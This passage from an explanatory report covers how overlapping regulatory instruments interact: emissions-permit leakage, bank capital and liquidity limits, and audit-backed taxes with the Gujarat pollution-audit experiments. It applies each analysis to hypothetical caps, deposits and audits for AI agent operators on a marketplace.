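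These later figures also assume that the rules stay as they were in 2022. In July 2021, the European Commission proposed removing every additional unused permit while the total number unused was between 833 million and 1,096 million. Perino and colleagues calculated that, under this proposal, national measures would work much as they do under a carbon tax until the total fell below 833 million, when W would jump back to 1.

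Announcing a measure early can make W greater than 1, so that the measure increases emissions. If firms expect a coal phase-out to make permits cheap in ten years, they have less reason to save permits now and use more of them. The EU then removes fewer permits because fewer are unused, and the cap ends up larger than it would have been without the announcement.

The problem with the Dutch floor was simpler. Power stations were already paying more than the minimum for EU permits, so the floor changed nothing. It was set to rise from €14.90 per tonne in 2022 to €31.90 in 2030, but as of mid-2024 the EU permit price was higher, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

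Germany has dealt with the waterbed effect directly since 2025 by selling fewer permits than it is entitled to, so that its coal phase-out lowers the EU total. In an April interview with CLICCS (2026), a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, Perino said that the EU was negotiating the market's future and that some member states wanted to abolish it. He proposed issuing fewer permits when the price falls and more when it rises. Firms would then take up only some of the permits that a national measure frees, because the falling price would also reduce the number on sale.

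### A waterbed without permits

A limit on an average can have the same effect as a cap, even without trading. US federal law sets a minimum average fuel economy for the new cars each manufacturer sells nationwide. In the 2000s, 14 states led by California planned stricter limits on greenhouse gases per mile, known as the Pavley limits.

Suppose the federal rule lets a carmaker's new cars emit an average of 300 grams per mile, and the carmaker sells half of its cars in the stricter states. Those states now require 270 grams. Complying brings the carmaker's national average down to 285, so it can sell larger cars in the other states until the average there reaches 330 and the national average returns to 300. The state rules then haven't reduced average emissions from new cars. This happens only if the federal limit was holding the carmaker back. A carmaker already well below 300 grams could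 have sold larger cars anyway, so the extra room makes no difference to it.

An early version of the study by Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009) describes a further leak through used cars. Stricter rules raise the price of new cars, so some households keep their old, less efficient ones for longer. The state rules could also speed up the invention of fuel-saving technology, which would benefit every state. But most of this benefit disappears, because better technology also makes the federal limit easier to meet and lets carmakers sell still more inefficient cars elsewhere.

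The final version of *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) estimates from a simulation that leakage would have been 74% in the first phase of the state limits. This figure combines L and W, which the formula above separates. Accounting for these losses roughly doubles the cost of each tonne avoided. The first phase never went ahead in that form, because in May 2009 the federal government agreed to tighten the national standard and the states agreed to drop their own. The tighter national standard removed most of the slack that the state rules would have created, but the study found that 65% leakage remained possible in the second phase.

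### Who gains from cheaper permits

A second instrument can change who causes harm even when the total stays the same. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2010) found in *Green promotes the dirtiest* that when a government already caps emissions from power stations, also requiring a minimum share of renewable electricity increases output from the dirtiest plants.

This happens because more renewable power lowers two prices at once. It lowers the price that fossil-fuel plants receive for electricity, which hurts all of them, and the price of permits, which helps each plant in proportion to its emissions. Suppose the electricity price falls by €8 per megawatt-hour and the permit price by €12 per tonne. A plant that burns lignite, a soft and very dirty coal, and emits one tonne per megawatt-hour loses €8 and saves €12. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes loses €8 and saves €4.80. The lignite plant therefore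 runs more and the gas plant less.

In the 2009 working version, Böhringer and Rosendahl simulated the German power market with emissions capped at 25% below their starting level. They then raised the required share of renewables from 13%, which the cap produced by itself, to 23%:

| | Cap alone | Cap and renewables requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 25% below start | 25% below start |
| Permit price per tonne | €20 | €8 |
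| Lignite output | 41% below start | 31% below start |
| Cost of compliance | €1.1 billion | €2.2 billion |

Lignite output was 17% higher with the requirement than without it, while gas output fell by almost half. If the only aim is to reduce emissions, the requirement is redundant and doubles the cost. Böhringer and Rosendahl leave open whether other benefits, such as energy security or new technology, could justify the extra cost. The shift towards lignite also affects local air pollution, which a cap on carbon dioxide doesn't limit.

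### Auditing one operator under a cap on agent actions

The same arithmetic applies to a platform that limits how often AI agents do something risky, such as moving money out of a customer's account. Suppose the platform allows 1,000 such actions a day and issues a tradable permit for each. It then starts auditing one operator far more often than the rest. At the current permit price, that operator turns down 100 risky jobs a day, and 30 of those customers hire other operators on the platform. Leakage is therefore 30%, and demand for permits falls by 70 a day.

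The outcome depends on how the platform limits the actions. Assume operators use ten more permits for every cent the price falls. Under a fixed cap, the price falls by 7 cents and operators take up all 70 permits. If the platform instead charges a fixed tax per action, the price doesn't move. If the cap shrinks by 15 permits for every cent the price falls, a drop of 2.8 cents restores the balance, because operators take up 28 permits and the platform withdraws the other 42.

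| Limit on risky actions | Fall in price | Actions per day after the audits | W | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 7 cents | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Cap that shrinks with the price | 2.8 cents | 958 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Tax per action | None | 930 | 0 | 0.70 |

The extra audits achieve nothing under the fixed cap, at least by this count. The platform could fix that without switching to a tax. If it followed Germany's example and withdrew 70 permits when the audits began, the price would stay the same and the total would fall to 930.

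The waterbed effect arises only if operators share a limit and that limit binds. If agents were performing only 700 risky actions a day under a cap of 1,000, none would be waiting to use the room freed by a second instrument. Giving each operator a separate, non-tradable limit would also prevent the effect. Banning trade under a shared limit is not enough, because in a first-come, first-served queue the next agent takes the free place.

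Counting actions can also be misleading, because some agents' transfers may be far riskier than others, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate. If the audited operator gives up its most dangerous jobs and other agents use the permits for safer ones, harm falls even though the count stays at 1,000. Harm rises if less careful operators use the permits. If audits lead an operator to do the same number of jobs more carefully, they don't free any permits, so a cap cancels none of that gain.

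A platform might respond by requiring more permits for riskier actions. This would bring the cap closer to a limit on harm, but Böhringer and Rosendahl's result would then apply. Anything that made permits cheaper would most help the operators with the riskiest jobs, because those jobs need the most permits.

### When agents move to a laxer platform

A cap covers only the platform that sets it. Suppose that, of the 70 jobs that didn't move to another operator on the platform, customers take 40 to a second platform with no limits and give up on the other 30. Under the tax, the total across both platforms then falls by 30 actions a day, not 70. Under the shrinking cap, it falls by only 2. Under the fixed cap, the first platform's records still show 1,000 actions a day, but the second platform has 40 more than before, so the audits increase the total unless cheaper permits draw some of those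 customers back.

The leakage rates here are assumptions, since no measurements of AI agents support them, but Perino and colleagues' formula indicates what would make them high. An operator that can start extra copies of an agent within minutes can expand a great deal for a small rise in price, so *S* is very large. As *S* grows, *D*/*S* shrinks towards zero and L approaches *d*, the relative harm of the rival's agents. If those agents are equally harmful, nearly all the harm that audits remove reappears elsewhere, and if they are more harmful, total harm rises. Computing costs, the work of connecting a new agent to a customer's systems, and customers' reluctance to hire an agent with no track record would slow this expansion.

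Reducing the demand for risky actions avoids much of the leakage, for the same reason that building wind farms causes less leakage than banning coal. If the platform offered customers a free tool that could check an account's balance but not move money, some customers would no longer need to give any agent full access. Leakage would then be negative, because operators on both platforms would lose risky work.

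Covering more of the market also reduces leakage. In the European estimates, extending the Dutch price floor to Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg lowers leakage from 85% to 61%, because fewer producers remain outside it. Platforms could similarly agree on common audit standards, but the laxest platform has the most to gain from staying out, since it picks up the customers the others turn away.

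## When several limits apply at once, which of them does the work?

A shared cap on risky actions has a waterbed effect only if it binds, meaning that operators would take more of those actions without it. Otherwise, the cap is slack. When several limits apply to the same bank or AI agent, usually only one or two bind, and a small change to any of the others has no effect. The best evidence comes from bank regulation, where a large bank must keep its balance sheet within four limits at once.

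### Four limits on one balance sheet

A bank's assets are mostly loans, bonds and cash. It pays for them with debt, chiefly customers' deposits and bonds it has issued, and with equity, the money that belongs to its owners. Losses reduce equity first. A bank can fail because losses use up its equity, or because depositors and lenders withdraw money faster than it can raise cash. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, international regulators agreed on a package called Basel III, which has two capital limits for the first danger and two liquidity limits for the second:

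- The leverage ratio sets a minimum for equity as a share of all assets, however safe or risky they are.
- The risk-weighted capital requirement sets a minimum for equity as a share of risk-weighted assets. The bank multiplies each asset by a weight, which is low for a government bond and high for a loan to a shaky company.
- The liquidity coverage ratio requires enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.
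- The net stable funding ratio requires enough funding that is likely to stay for a year, such as equity and long-term debt, to support assets the bank can't sell quickly.

*Simplifying Basel III* (Casellina, Castrén and colleagues, 2026) says that regulators developed the capital and liquidity rules separately, without explicitly considering how they might interact.

### Why so few limits bind

All four rules restrict the same two quantities: *r*, the share of assets that are risky, and *b*, the share of funding that is debt. Equity is then 1 − *b*. If safe assets need no equity and count in full as liquid, the rules are:

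- Leverage ratio: 1 − *b* ≥ *L*
- Risk-weighted capital: 1 − *b* ≥ *R* × *w* × *r*
- Liquidity coverage: 1 − *r* ≥ *a* × *b*
- Stable funding: (1 − *b*) + *s* × *b* ≥ *n* × *r*

*L* and *R* are the two required capital ratios, and *w* is the average weight on risky assets. The run-off rate, *a*, is the share of debt that the rule assumes creditors will withdraw within 30 days. In the last rule, *s* is the share of debt that counts as stable, and *n* is the share of risky assets that needs stable funding.

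Casellina and colleagues assume a leverage ratio of 3%, a risk-weighted requirement of 12% and a risk weight of 0.5. The risk-weighted rule requires equity of 0.12 × 0.5 × *r*, or 6% of the risky assets *r*.

| Risky share of assets | Equity under the leverage ratio | Equity under the risk-weighted rule | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1.2% | Leverage ratio |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | Both |
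| 80% | 3% | 4.8% | Risk-weighted rule |

The bank needs the larger of the two amounts, not their sum. Both limits bind at once only if risky assets are exactly half of the total. Likewise, the two liquidity rules both bind only if the bank is at the point where they cross.

A bank that wants the highest return on its equity will increase both *r* and *b*, since risky assets earn more than safe ones and debt costs less than equity. With a run-off rate of 0.15, it can reach 86% risky assets and 5.1% equity. Its safe assets, 14% of the total, then just cover the assumed withdrawals. The risk-weighted capital limit and the liquidity limit both bind at this point. Raising the minimum leverage ratio from 3% to 4% would change nothing, but raising it to 6% would make it the binding capital limit, and the risk-weighted limit would no longer bind.

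The number of limits that bind at once depends on how many quantities the decision-maker chooses. A bank that chooses two quantities, for example, will rarely be constrained by more than two limits, however many regulators add.

But a limit that doesn't bind at some banks can still matter to the system. Suppose two banks of equal size, with risky assets making up 20% and 80% of their portfolios, would hold almost no equity if left alone. Either the leverage ratio or the risk-weighted rule alone would raise their average equity to 3%. With both, the first bank holds 3% and the second 4.8%, an average of 3.9%. The two rules are therefore partial substitutes across the system, even though only one rule binds at each bank.

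Casellina and colleagues call capital rules and liquidity rules "substitutes" in a looser sense, meaning that regulators can make balance sheets safer by tightening either kind. They add that the two affect particular business lines differently. For example, stricter risk weights discourage loans to heavily indebted companies, while stricter liquidity rules discourage long-term lending.

### Which limits are closest for European banks

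Casellina and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these equations to 87 of the European Union's largest banks, which held over 92% of the EU banking system's assets, at the end of 2024. Almost all banks keep more equity and liquid assets than the rules require, so the researchers looked for the limit each bank would reach first if it took on more debt or more risky assets.

The risk-weighted rule was the closer capital limit for 71 banks, and the leverage ratio was closer for 16. Among the liquidity limits, 72 banks would have hit the coverage ratio first and nine the stable funding ratio. The other six would have hit the risk-weighted rule before either liquidity limit.

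They then calculated how much stricter the coverage ratio would have to be to make the stable funding ratio redundant for every bank. The typical affected bank's run-off rate would have to rise by about a quarter, for example from 0.15 to 0.19. Regulators could achieve much of this by closing a gap in the coverage ratio, which assumes that none of the debt due in more than 30 days will be withdrawn.

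A limit other than the closest one on this list may shape a bank's decisions. European banks must also hold a minimum amount of equity and bonds that can absorb losses if the bank fails, and many may be nearer to that requirement than to any of the four. Managers also keep a margin above the legal minimum. In the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, Barclays' capital ratio would have fallen to 8.8%, still above its 7.2% minimum, but the bank planned actions that would keep the ratio at 9.3%.

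### Testing losses and withdrawals together

A stress test estimates whether a bank would still meet its limits after a severe shock. Supervisors normally test for losses and for withdrawals separately. When Casellina and colleagues tested capital alone, the median bank could lose 2.5% of its total assets before reaching the risk-weighted limit. In their liquidity test, the median outflow, weighted by bank size, was 10.2% of assets.

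Their joint test measures how large a loss and outflow a bank can bear together before it reaches a capital limit and a liquidity limit at the same time. The loss it could bear rose by a median of 0.34 percentage points of total assets and the tolerable outflow barely changed, although one might expect both to fall.

Withdrawals can loosen a risk-weighted capital limit because a bank pays departing depositors by selling safe assets, some of which carry a small risk weight. Suppose a bank has $70 billion of risky assets with a weight of 50% and $30 billion of safe ones with a weight of 10%. Its risk-weighted assets are $38 billion, so under a 12% rule it needs $4.56 billion of equity. If it has $6 billion, it can lose $1.53 billion on its risky assets before it reaches the limit. If depositors then withdraw $15 billion and the bank sells half its safe assets to pay them, its risk-weighted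 assets fall by $1.5 billion and the loss it can take rises to $1.72 billion.

The joint test also changed which capital limit banks reached first. Of the 17 banks that reached the leverage ratio first in the separate loss test, 12 reached the risk-weighted limit first in the joint test. One bank switched the other way.

These results show that separate capital tests can overstate a bank's weakness, but a combined crisis can still be severe. The arithmetic assumes that the bank sells its safe assets at full value and that losses don't set off withdrawals. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank disclosed a loss of about $1.8 billion on its bonds and failed to raise new equity to cover it. Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

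### Why a slack limit may be worth keeping

The stable funding ratio may bind few banks, but Behn, Corrias and Rola-Janicka (2019), in *On the interaction between different bank liquidity requirements*, concluded from data on 224 euro-area banks that it is still needed. About a third of the banks had a smaller surplus of stable funding than of liquid assets, so the stable funding ratio was a tighter limit for them than the liquidity coverage ratio. Several banks met the coverage ratio but failed the stable funding ratio. The stable funding ratio was tighter mainly for banks that borrow from financial markets instead of households, and for those that do little lending.

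Part of the disagreement is about timing and measurement. The data of Behn and colleagues end in 2017, before the EU made the stable funding ratio compulsory, and some banks were still adjusting to it. Their sample also includes many smaller banks. In addition, "tighter" can mean either a smaller surplus or a lower ratio. In their example, a bank has 10 of liquid assets against 5 of possible withdrawals, and 85 of stable funding against a need for 75. The liquidity requirement is tighter by surplus (5 against 10), but the stable funding requirement is tighter by ratio (1.13 against 2.0).

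The two studies' calculations are compatible. Casellina and colleagues accept that the two rules bind different banks, but argue that a stricter coverage ratio could serve the purposes of both. *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou, 2026) gives some support to this argument. It found that the coverage ratio led banks to replace short-term debt with longer-term debt, which is also the aim of the stable funding ratio.

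A better reason to keep a slack limit is that it provides a backstop if the binding limit rests on a bad measurement. In the earlier example, a bank with 80% risky assets needs 4.8% equity. Large banks can often estimate their own risk weights with internal models that supervisors approve. If such a model puts the average weight at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the risk-weighted requirement falls to 2.4%, but the leverage ratio then binds and keeps equity at 3%.

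The European data suggest that the risk is real. Every bank with more than about 80% risky assets and 93% debt used internal models. Among universal banks that operate across borders, those with more risky assets also had more debt, although a risk-based rule should produce the reverse. But when the riskiness of their assets was measured with their own risk weights, the same banks lined up closely along the limit. Casellina and colleagues suggest that the banks may be using the flexibility of their models to produce this result.

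The leverage ratio acted as a backstop for the 17 banks that reached it before any other limit in the loss test. These banks looked safer than the others by the risk-weighted measure, with capital of 21% against 18%, but they had less capital as a share of all assets, at 5.3% against 6.9%.

The strongest evidence for using several ratios comes from bank failures. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) used the 2006 accounts of 76 large banks to test which ratios would have identified those that failed in the financial crisis. A simple rule flagged any bank whose ratio was below a threshold. When three ratios were combined, falling below any one threshold was enough. Flagged banks that failed counted as hits, and flagged banks that survived counted as false alarms.

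For hit rates below 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together. Above 80%, the combination gave fewer false alarms. It also needed less demanding thresholds, as the figures for a hit rate of 85% show.

| Ratio | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in the set of three |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Stable funding | 109% | 76% |

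The leverage ratio, which does not constrain most European banks today, was the best single predictor of the three in 2006. The worst was the risk-weighted ratio, the only one that most regulators enforced before the crisis. In North America, where regulators already enforced a leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio predicted better than the leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once it is a target, though they note that banks in different regions also faced different risks. The study tested the ratios as warning signs, and banks would have behaved differently if regulators had enforced all three.

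Conditions can also change which limits matter. *Basel III joint regulatory constraints* (Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle, 2025) uses data on 54 French banks from 2014 to 2023 to estimate how each pair of regulatory ratios affected loan growth. Over the whole period, only one of six pairs had an effect measurably different from the sum of its two separate effects. In periods of high market stress, two pairs did, and for weak banks in those periods the leverage ratio interacted with both liquidity ratios. In these cases the ratios acted as partial substitutes. The effects were small, and the estimates for the stable funding ratio came from only 25 banks. The study also measured lending, so it gives better evidence of the drawbacks of layering limits than of the protection they provide.

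Clerc and colleagues regard the leverage ratio as the tighter capital limit for their banks on average, unlike the 87-bank study. Much of this difference may come from what each study counts as the risk-weighted requirement. A 3% leverage ratio is the tighter limit when the average risk weight on assets is below 3% divided by that requirement. This threshold is 50% for a requirement of 6% and 35% for one of 8.5%, the range in the French study. For a requirement of 12%, it is 25%. The French banks' average risk weight was 38%, so which limit is tighter for them depends on the requirement used.

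People who agree that there are too many rules disagree about which to drop. Casellina and colleagues find that the risk-weighted rule and the coverage ratio account for nearly all the constraint on banks. The Veblen Institute, a think tank that campaigns for economic reform, would keep the other two rules. It argues that banks can manipulate the internal models behind risk weights, and that a well-set leverage ratio would be simpler and more transparent. Counting which limits bind can't settle this disagreement, because that method takes the banks' risk measurements as given.

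### When a limit encourages the wrong risks

A binding leverage ratio can encourage risk-taking. The bank in the earlier example, with 20% risky assets and 3% equity, can sell government bonds and make risky loans until risky assets reach half of its total, without adding equity. If the loans earn two percentage points more than the bonds, the bank earns an extra $0.60 a year per $100 of assets, which is 20% of its $3 of equity. Under the risk-weighted rule alone, the same switch would have required an extra $1.80 of equity.

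The risk-weighted rule stops the bank at 50%, so each capital limit makes up for a weakness in the other. But if the bank would otherwise have stayed at 20%, the leverage ratio has raised its equity and its risk in the same proportion. Casellina and colleagues note that higher leverage requirements make it harder for banks to hold safe assets, but they don't measure how much banks switch to risky ones.

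Liquidity rules can have a similar effect. *Liquidity Regulation and Bank Risk Taking on the Horizon* (Bosshardt, Kakhbod and Saidi, 2023) found that when US liquidity requirements tightened, banks with more stable funding took more risk with the assets they could not easily sell.

Risk can also move to banks outside the rule. The US coverage ratio applied to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Sundaresan and Xiao (2024), in *Liquidity regulation and banks*, report that these banks bought more than $1 trillion of liquid assets, raising their average liquidity ratio from about 95% before the rule to about 120% by the end of 2017. The banks furthest below the requirement cut their lending most. Smaller banks took up some of that lending, and their own liquidity ratios fell. Those ratios fell more at small banks that competed with more large ones, which suggests the rule was at least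 partly responsible.

This was leakage, but far from complete. The large banks held about 80% of all assets, so the system as a whole became more liquid. The small banks also still had higher ratios on average than the large ones, although they find it harder to raise cash in a crisis.

Two reforms together opened another route. *Unintended Consequences of Post-Crisis Liquidity Regulation* (Sundaresan and Xiao, 2019) describes how banks met the coverage ratio partly by borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are US government-sponsored lenders. Those lenders borrowed more from money market funds, which a separate reform had discouraged from lending to private firms. The banks looked more liquid, but the chain of short-term borrowing behind them had grown longer.

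Sundaresan and Xiao (2024) used a model to compare possible remedies. The coverage ratio closed about half of the welfare gap between no regulation and the ideal outcome, and a stricter version did no better. Up to 70% of the gap closed when banks could also pay the central bank a fee for a guaranteed credit line and count the unused line towards the limit. The fee still discourages risky funding, but banks no longer have to fill their balance sheets with liquid assets.

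### Three limits on one agent

Suppose the agent marketplace sets three limits for agents that write supplier reports. The operator must deposit $5 for each open job, and the agent's customer rating and audit score must each stay above a minimum. The operator has deposited $1,000, enough for 200 open jobs.

The agent has a fixed amount of computing power for checking its work, so the more jobs it takes on, the less carefully it can check each one. The operator decides how to divide that computing power between checking the figures, which auditors inspect, and checking the clarity of the writing, which customers notice. Assume that if a share *f* goes to the figures, the audit minimum allows 240 × *f* jobs and the rating floor allows 360 × (1 − *f*).

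| Effort spent on figures | Jobs the audit minimum allows | Jobs the rating floor allows | Jobs the deposit allows | Jobs taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 60% | 144 | 144 | 200 | 144 |
| 70% | 168 | 108 | 200 | 108 |

At 50%, the audit minimum binds. An operator who wants more jobs moves effort from the writing to the figures, until the rating floor also binds at 144 jobs. As with the bank, two choices lead to two binding limits. Raising the deposit to $6 per job would change nothing, because it would still allow 166 jobs. A stricter audit minimum would reduce the number of jobs but also draw more effort away from the writing.

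The deposit therefore looks like the limit to drop, but the platform should first work out what happens when each of the other limits is missing.

| Limits that work | Jobs taken |
|---|---|
| All three | 144 |
| Audit and rating | 144 |
| Audit and deposit | 200 |
| Rating and deposit | 200 |
| Audit only | 240 |

The deposit is redundant while ratings are genuine. If the operator buys cheap fake ratings, the deposit keeps the total at 200 instead of 240. If audits fail too, the deposit is the only limit left. It may also be the binding limit for other operators. For example, one that has just joined with $300 can take only 60 jobs.

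The platform could instead drop the deposit and audit newcomers more often, much as Casellina and colleagues would tighten one liquidity rule to replace another. New operators would still face a limit, but the platform would lose its backstop and again depend entirely on ratings and audits.

A flat deposit, like a leverage ratio, ignores differences in risk. Summarising a public document and moving money out of a customer's account both use up $5, so if the deposit is the binding limit, the operator fills its 200 places with the jobs that pay best, which may be the most dangerous. The platform could demand larger deposits for riskier jobs, but operators would then have a reason to describe risky jobs as safe, just as banks gain from low risk weights. It therefore makes sense to keep a flat minimum deposit for every job.

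The deposit can also be stress-tested against two shocks at once. With 144 open jobs, $720 of it is in use, so the operator can forfeit $280 in penalties before it has to turn work away. If bad ratings also reduce its jobs to 100, it can forfeit $500. As with the banks, the second shock seems to make the first easier to bear, but only if the lost customers don't claim compensation. If they left because the agent invented figures, some will claim it from the same deposit, and the $500 may not be enough.

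## Does a tax on harm work without audits?

The platform can easily enforce the deposit on the agent marketplace because it can count an operator's open jobs itself. A tax on harm is harder to enforce when only the operator knows how much harm its agents have done, because the operator may neither report the harm nor pay the tax unless somebody checks.

### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an operator owes a tax of *t* dollars on each unit of harm that it reports. The platform audits the operator with probability *p*. An audit uncovers everything the operator has hidden, and the operator then pays the tax plus a fine of *f* dollars on every hidden unit. A reported unit therefore costs *t*, and a hidden one costs *p*(*t* + *f*) on average. An operator that cares only about its average cost will report honestly only if:

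*p*(*t* + *f*) ≥ *t*

Suppose an operator has a 25% chance of being audited and, if caught, owes the tax plus a $40 fine on each hidden unit of harm. With a tax of $10 per unit, hiding a unit has an expected cost of 0.25 × $50 = $12.50, which is more than the tax, so the operator reports everything. Raising the tax to $20 increases the expected cost of hiding to only 0.25 × $60 = $15, so the operator hides everything. The operator switches from reporting to hiding when the tax rises above $13.33.

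The higher tax still deters some harm, because each unit costs the operator $15 instead of $10. But once the operator is hiding, every extra dollar of tax adds only 25 cents to that cost. The table is for an operator that causes 100 units of harm when harm is free, and two fewer for every dollar that a unit costs it.

| Tax per unit | Cost of a unit to the operator | Actual harm | Reported harm | Average payment to the platform |
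|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| $10 | $10 | 80 | 80 | $800 |
| $20 | $15 | 70 | 0 | $1,050 |
| $30 | $17.50 | 65 | 0 | $1,138 |

Doubling the tax from $10 to $20 prevents 10 more units of harm, half as many as it would if the operator stayed honest. It also eliminates the reports, and because the platform's income rises, the platform may not notice the damage.

Other instruments rely on those reports. A platform can't enforce a cap on risky actions that it can't count, a circuit breaker won't respond to incidents that nobody records, and a reputation score based on reported harm would be spotless for an operator that reports none. If the platform audits a random 25% of operators, it can still estimate total harm by multiplying the harm it finds by four, but it won't know which of the unaudited operators caused the rest.

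The first row of the table shows that audits don't reduce harm without a tax. The operator avoids the fine by reporting all 100 units, owes nothing on them, and causes as much harm as before. A tax without audits also fails, because the operator can hide harm without being fined. Either instrument alone leaves harm at 100 units, while a $10 tax with audits lowers it to 80. The two are therefore complements, and the whole 20-unit reduction is an interaction effect.

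This result depends on the fine punishing only concealment. In the earlier example of supplier reports, the penalty was for inventing figures, so audits could deter that harm without a tax.

### Tying the fine to the tax

The conflict between a high tax and honest reports disappears if the fine is a multiple *k* of the tax. Replacing *f* with *kt* gives *p*(1 + *k*)*t* ≥ *t*. The tax cancels out, leaving:

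*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *k*)

If the fine is three times the tax, auditing 25% of operators is enough to deter evasion at any tax rate. A fixed fine of $40 is four times a $10 tax but only twice a $20 tax, so doubling the tax raises the necessary audit rate from 20% to 33%. The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki similarly showed in 1974 that a higher income tax rate need not encourage evasion if the penalty depends on the tax evaded.

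An operator can't pay an unlimited fine. Suppose the tax is $20 per unit of harm, the fine is another $60 per unit, and the operator has caused 60 units. Reporting them costs $1,200. If the operator hides them and the platform audits it, the bill is $4,800. But if the platform can seize only the operator's $1,000 deposit and the chance of an audit is one in four, hiding costs $250 on average. The deposit would have to be $4,800 for hiding to cost as much as reporting. A deposit may therefore be needed to make the fine credible, even if it looks redundant as a limit on the number of jobs.

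If auditors find only half of the hidden harm, a 25% audit rate works like a rate of 12.5%, and the fine must be seven times the tax instead of three times. Auditors who don't want to find harm will find even less of it.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

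Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
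- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks found that 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

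Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about 10% of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations.

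Gujarat didn't tax each unit of pollution, so a plant within the limits gained little by polluting even less. With a tax, honest audits would have affected what every plant owed. The experiment supports the idea that truthful measurement deters pollution, but it didn't test a tax.

The experiment also doesn't establish which of the four changes mattered most. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The other changes probably depended on one another. Back-checks alone would do little if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor, and a bribe could undo the effect of higher fees.

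Auditors of AI face a similar conflict of interest because, as *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points out, they compete to sell their services to the companies they check. The agent marketplace could copy the Gujarat arrangement by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. But a platform that earns a commission on every job may also prefer lenient auditors, so someone else should run the back-checks. These could be more precise than in Gujarat, where a plant's pollution might have changed between the two visits. If the platform keeps permanent records, a second auditor can examine the same job as the first.

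### Why extra inspections did so little

Besides requiring private audits, the Gujarat regulator sent its own inspectors to factories. In a second experiment, it doubled the inspection rate at 480 plants, chose the extra visits at random, and left another 480 plants on the usual schedule. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly.

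The likely reason is that the extra visits were badly aimed, because they were random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

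The regulator managed this with poor information, but it seems to have known more than it could learn from its own measurements. It never saw the researchers' readings, yet in the year after the experiment it made about 0.7 more visits, on average, to plants where they had found pollution above five times the legal limit than to plants within the limit. Kang and Silveira also find value in regulators' discretion, in their case over punishments for water pollution in California. They estimate that preventing regulators from adapting punishments to individual polluters would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance where violations do the most harm.

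In the reporting model, targeting suspects lowers the audit probability for everyone else. Suppose a platform can audit 25 of its 100 operators. If it audits at random, each has a 25% chance of being audited, and with a $40 fine all of them report honestly at a $10 tax. If it instead audits 20 suspects, the other 80 share five audits, so each faces a 6.25% chance and will hide harm at any tax above $2.67. Targeting makes sense if the suspects cause most of the harm, but the platform then loses the honest reports of the rest. It also can't estimate total harm by scaling up what it finds among suspects, so it would still need some random audits.

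The two Gujarat experiments overlapped, which makes them one of the few cases with all four measurements of a pair of instruments. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) contains the estimates behind these approximate shares of pollution readings within the legal limit:

| | Usual inspections | Extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual audits** | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| **Reformed audits** | 64.3% | 64.3% |

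Extra inspections alone raised compliance by 3.7 percentage points and reformed audits alone by 2.9, but together they raised it by only 2.9. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that extra inspections added nothing at plants that already had honest auditors. However, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction effect runs from about −11 to +3 points, so combining the two could lower compliance or raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The compliance measure also misses the main benefit of the reformed audits, because a plant that cuts its pollution from ten times the limit to five times still counts as a violator.

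Duflo and colleagues also tested a cheaper measure. Shortly before the final survey, the regulator sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

### When people read a fine as a price

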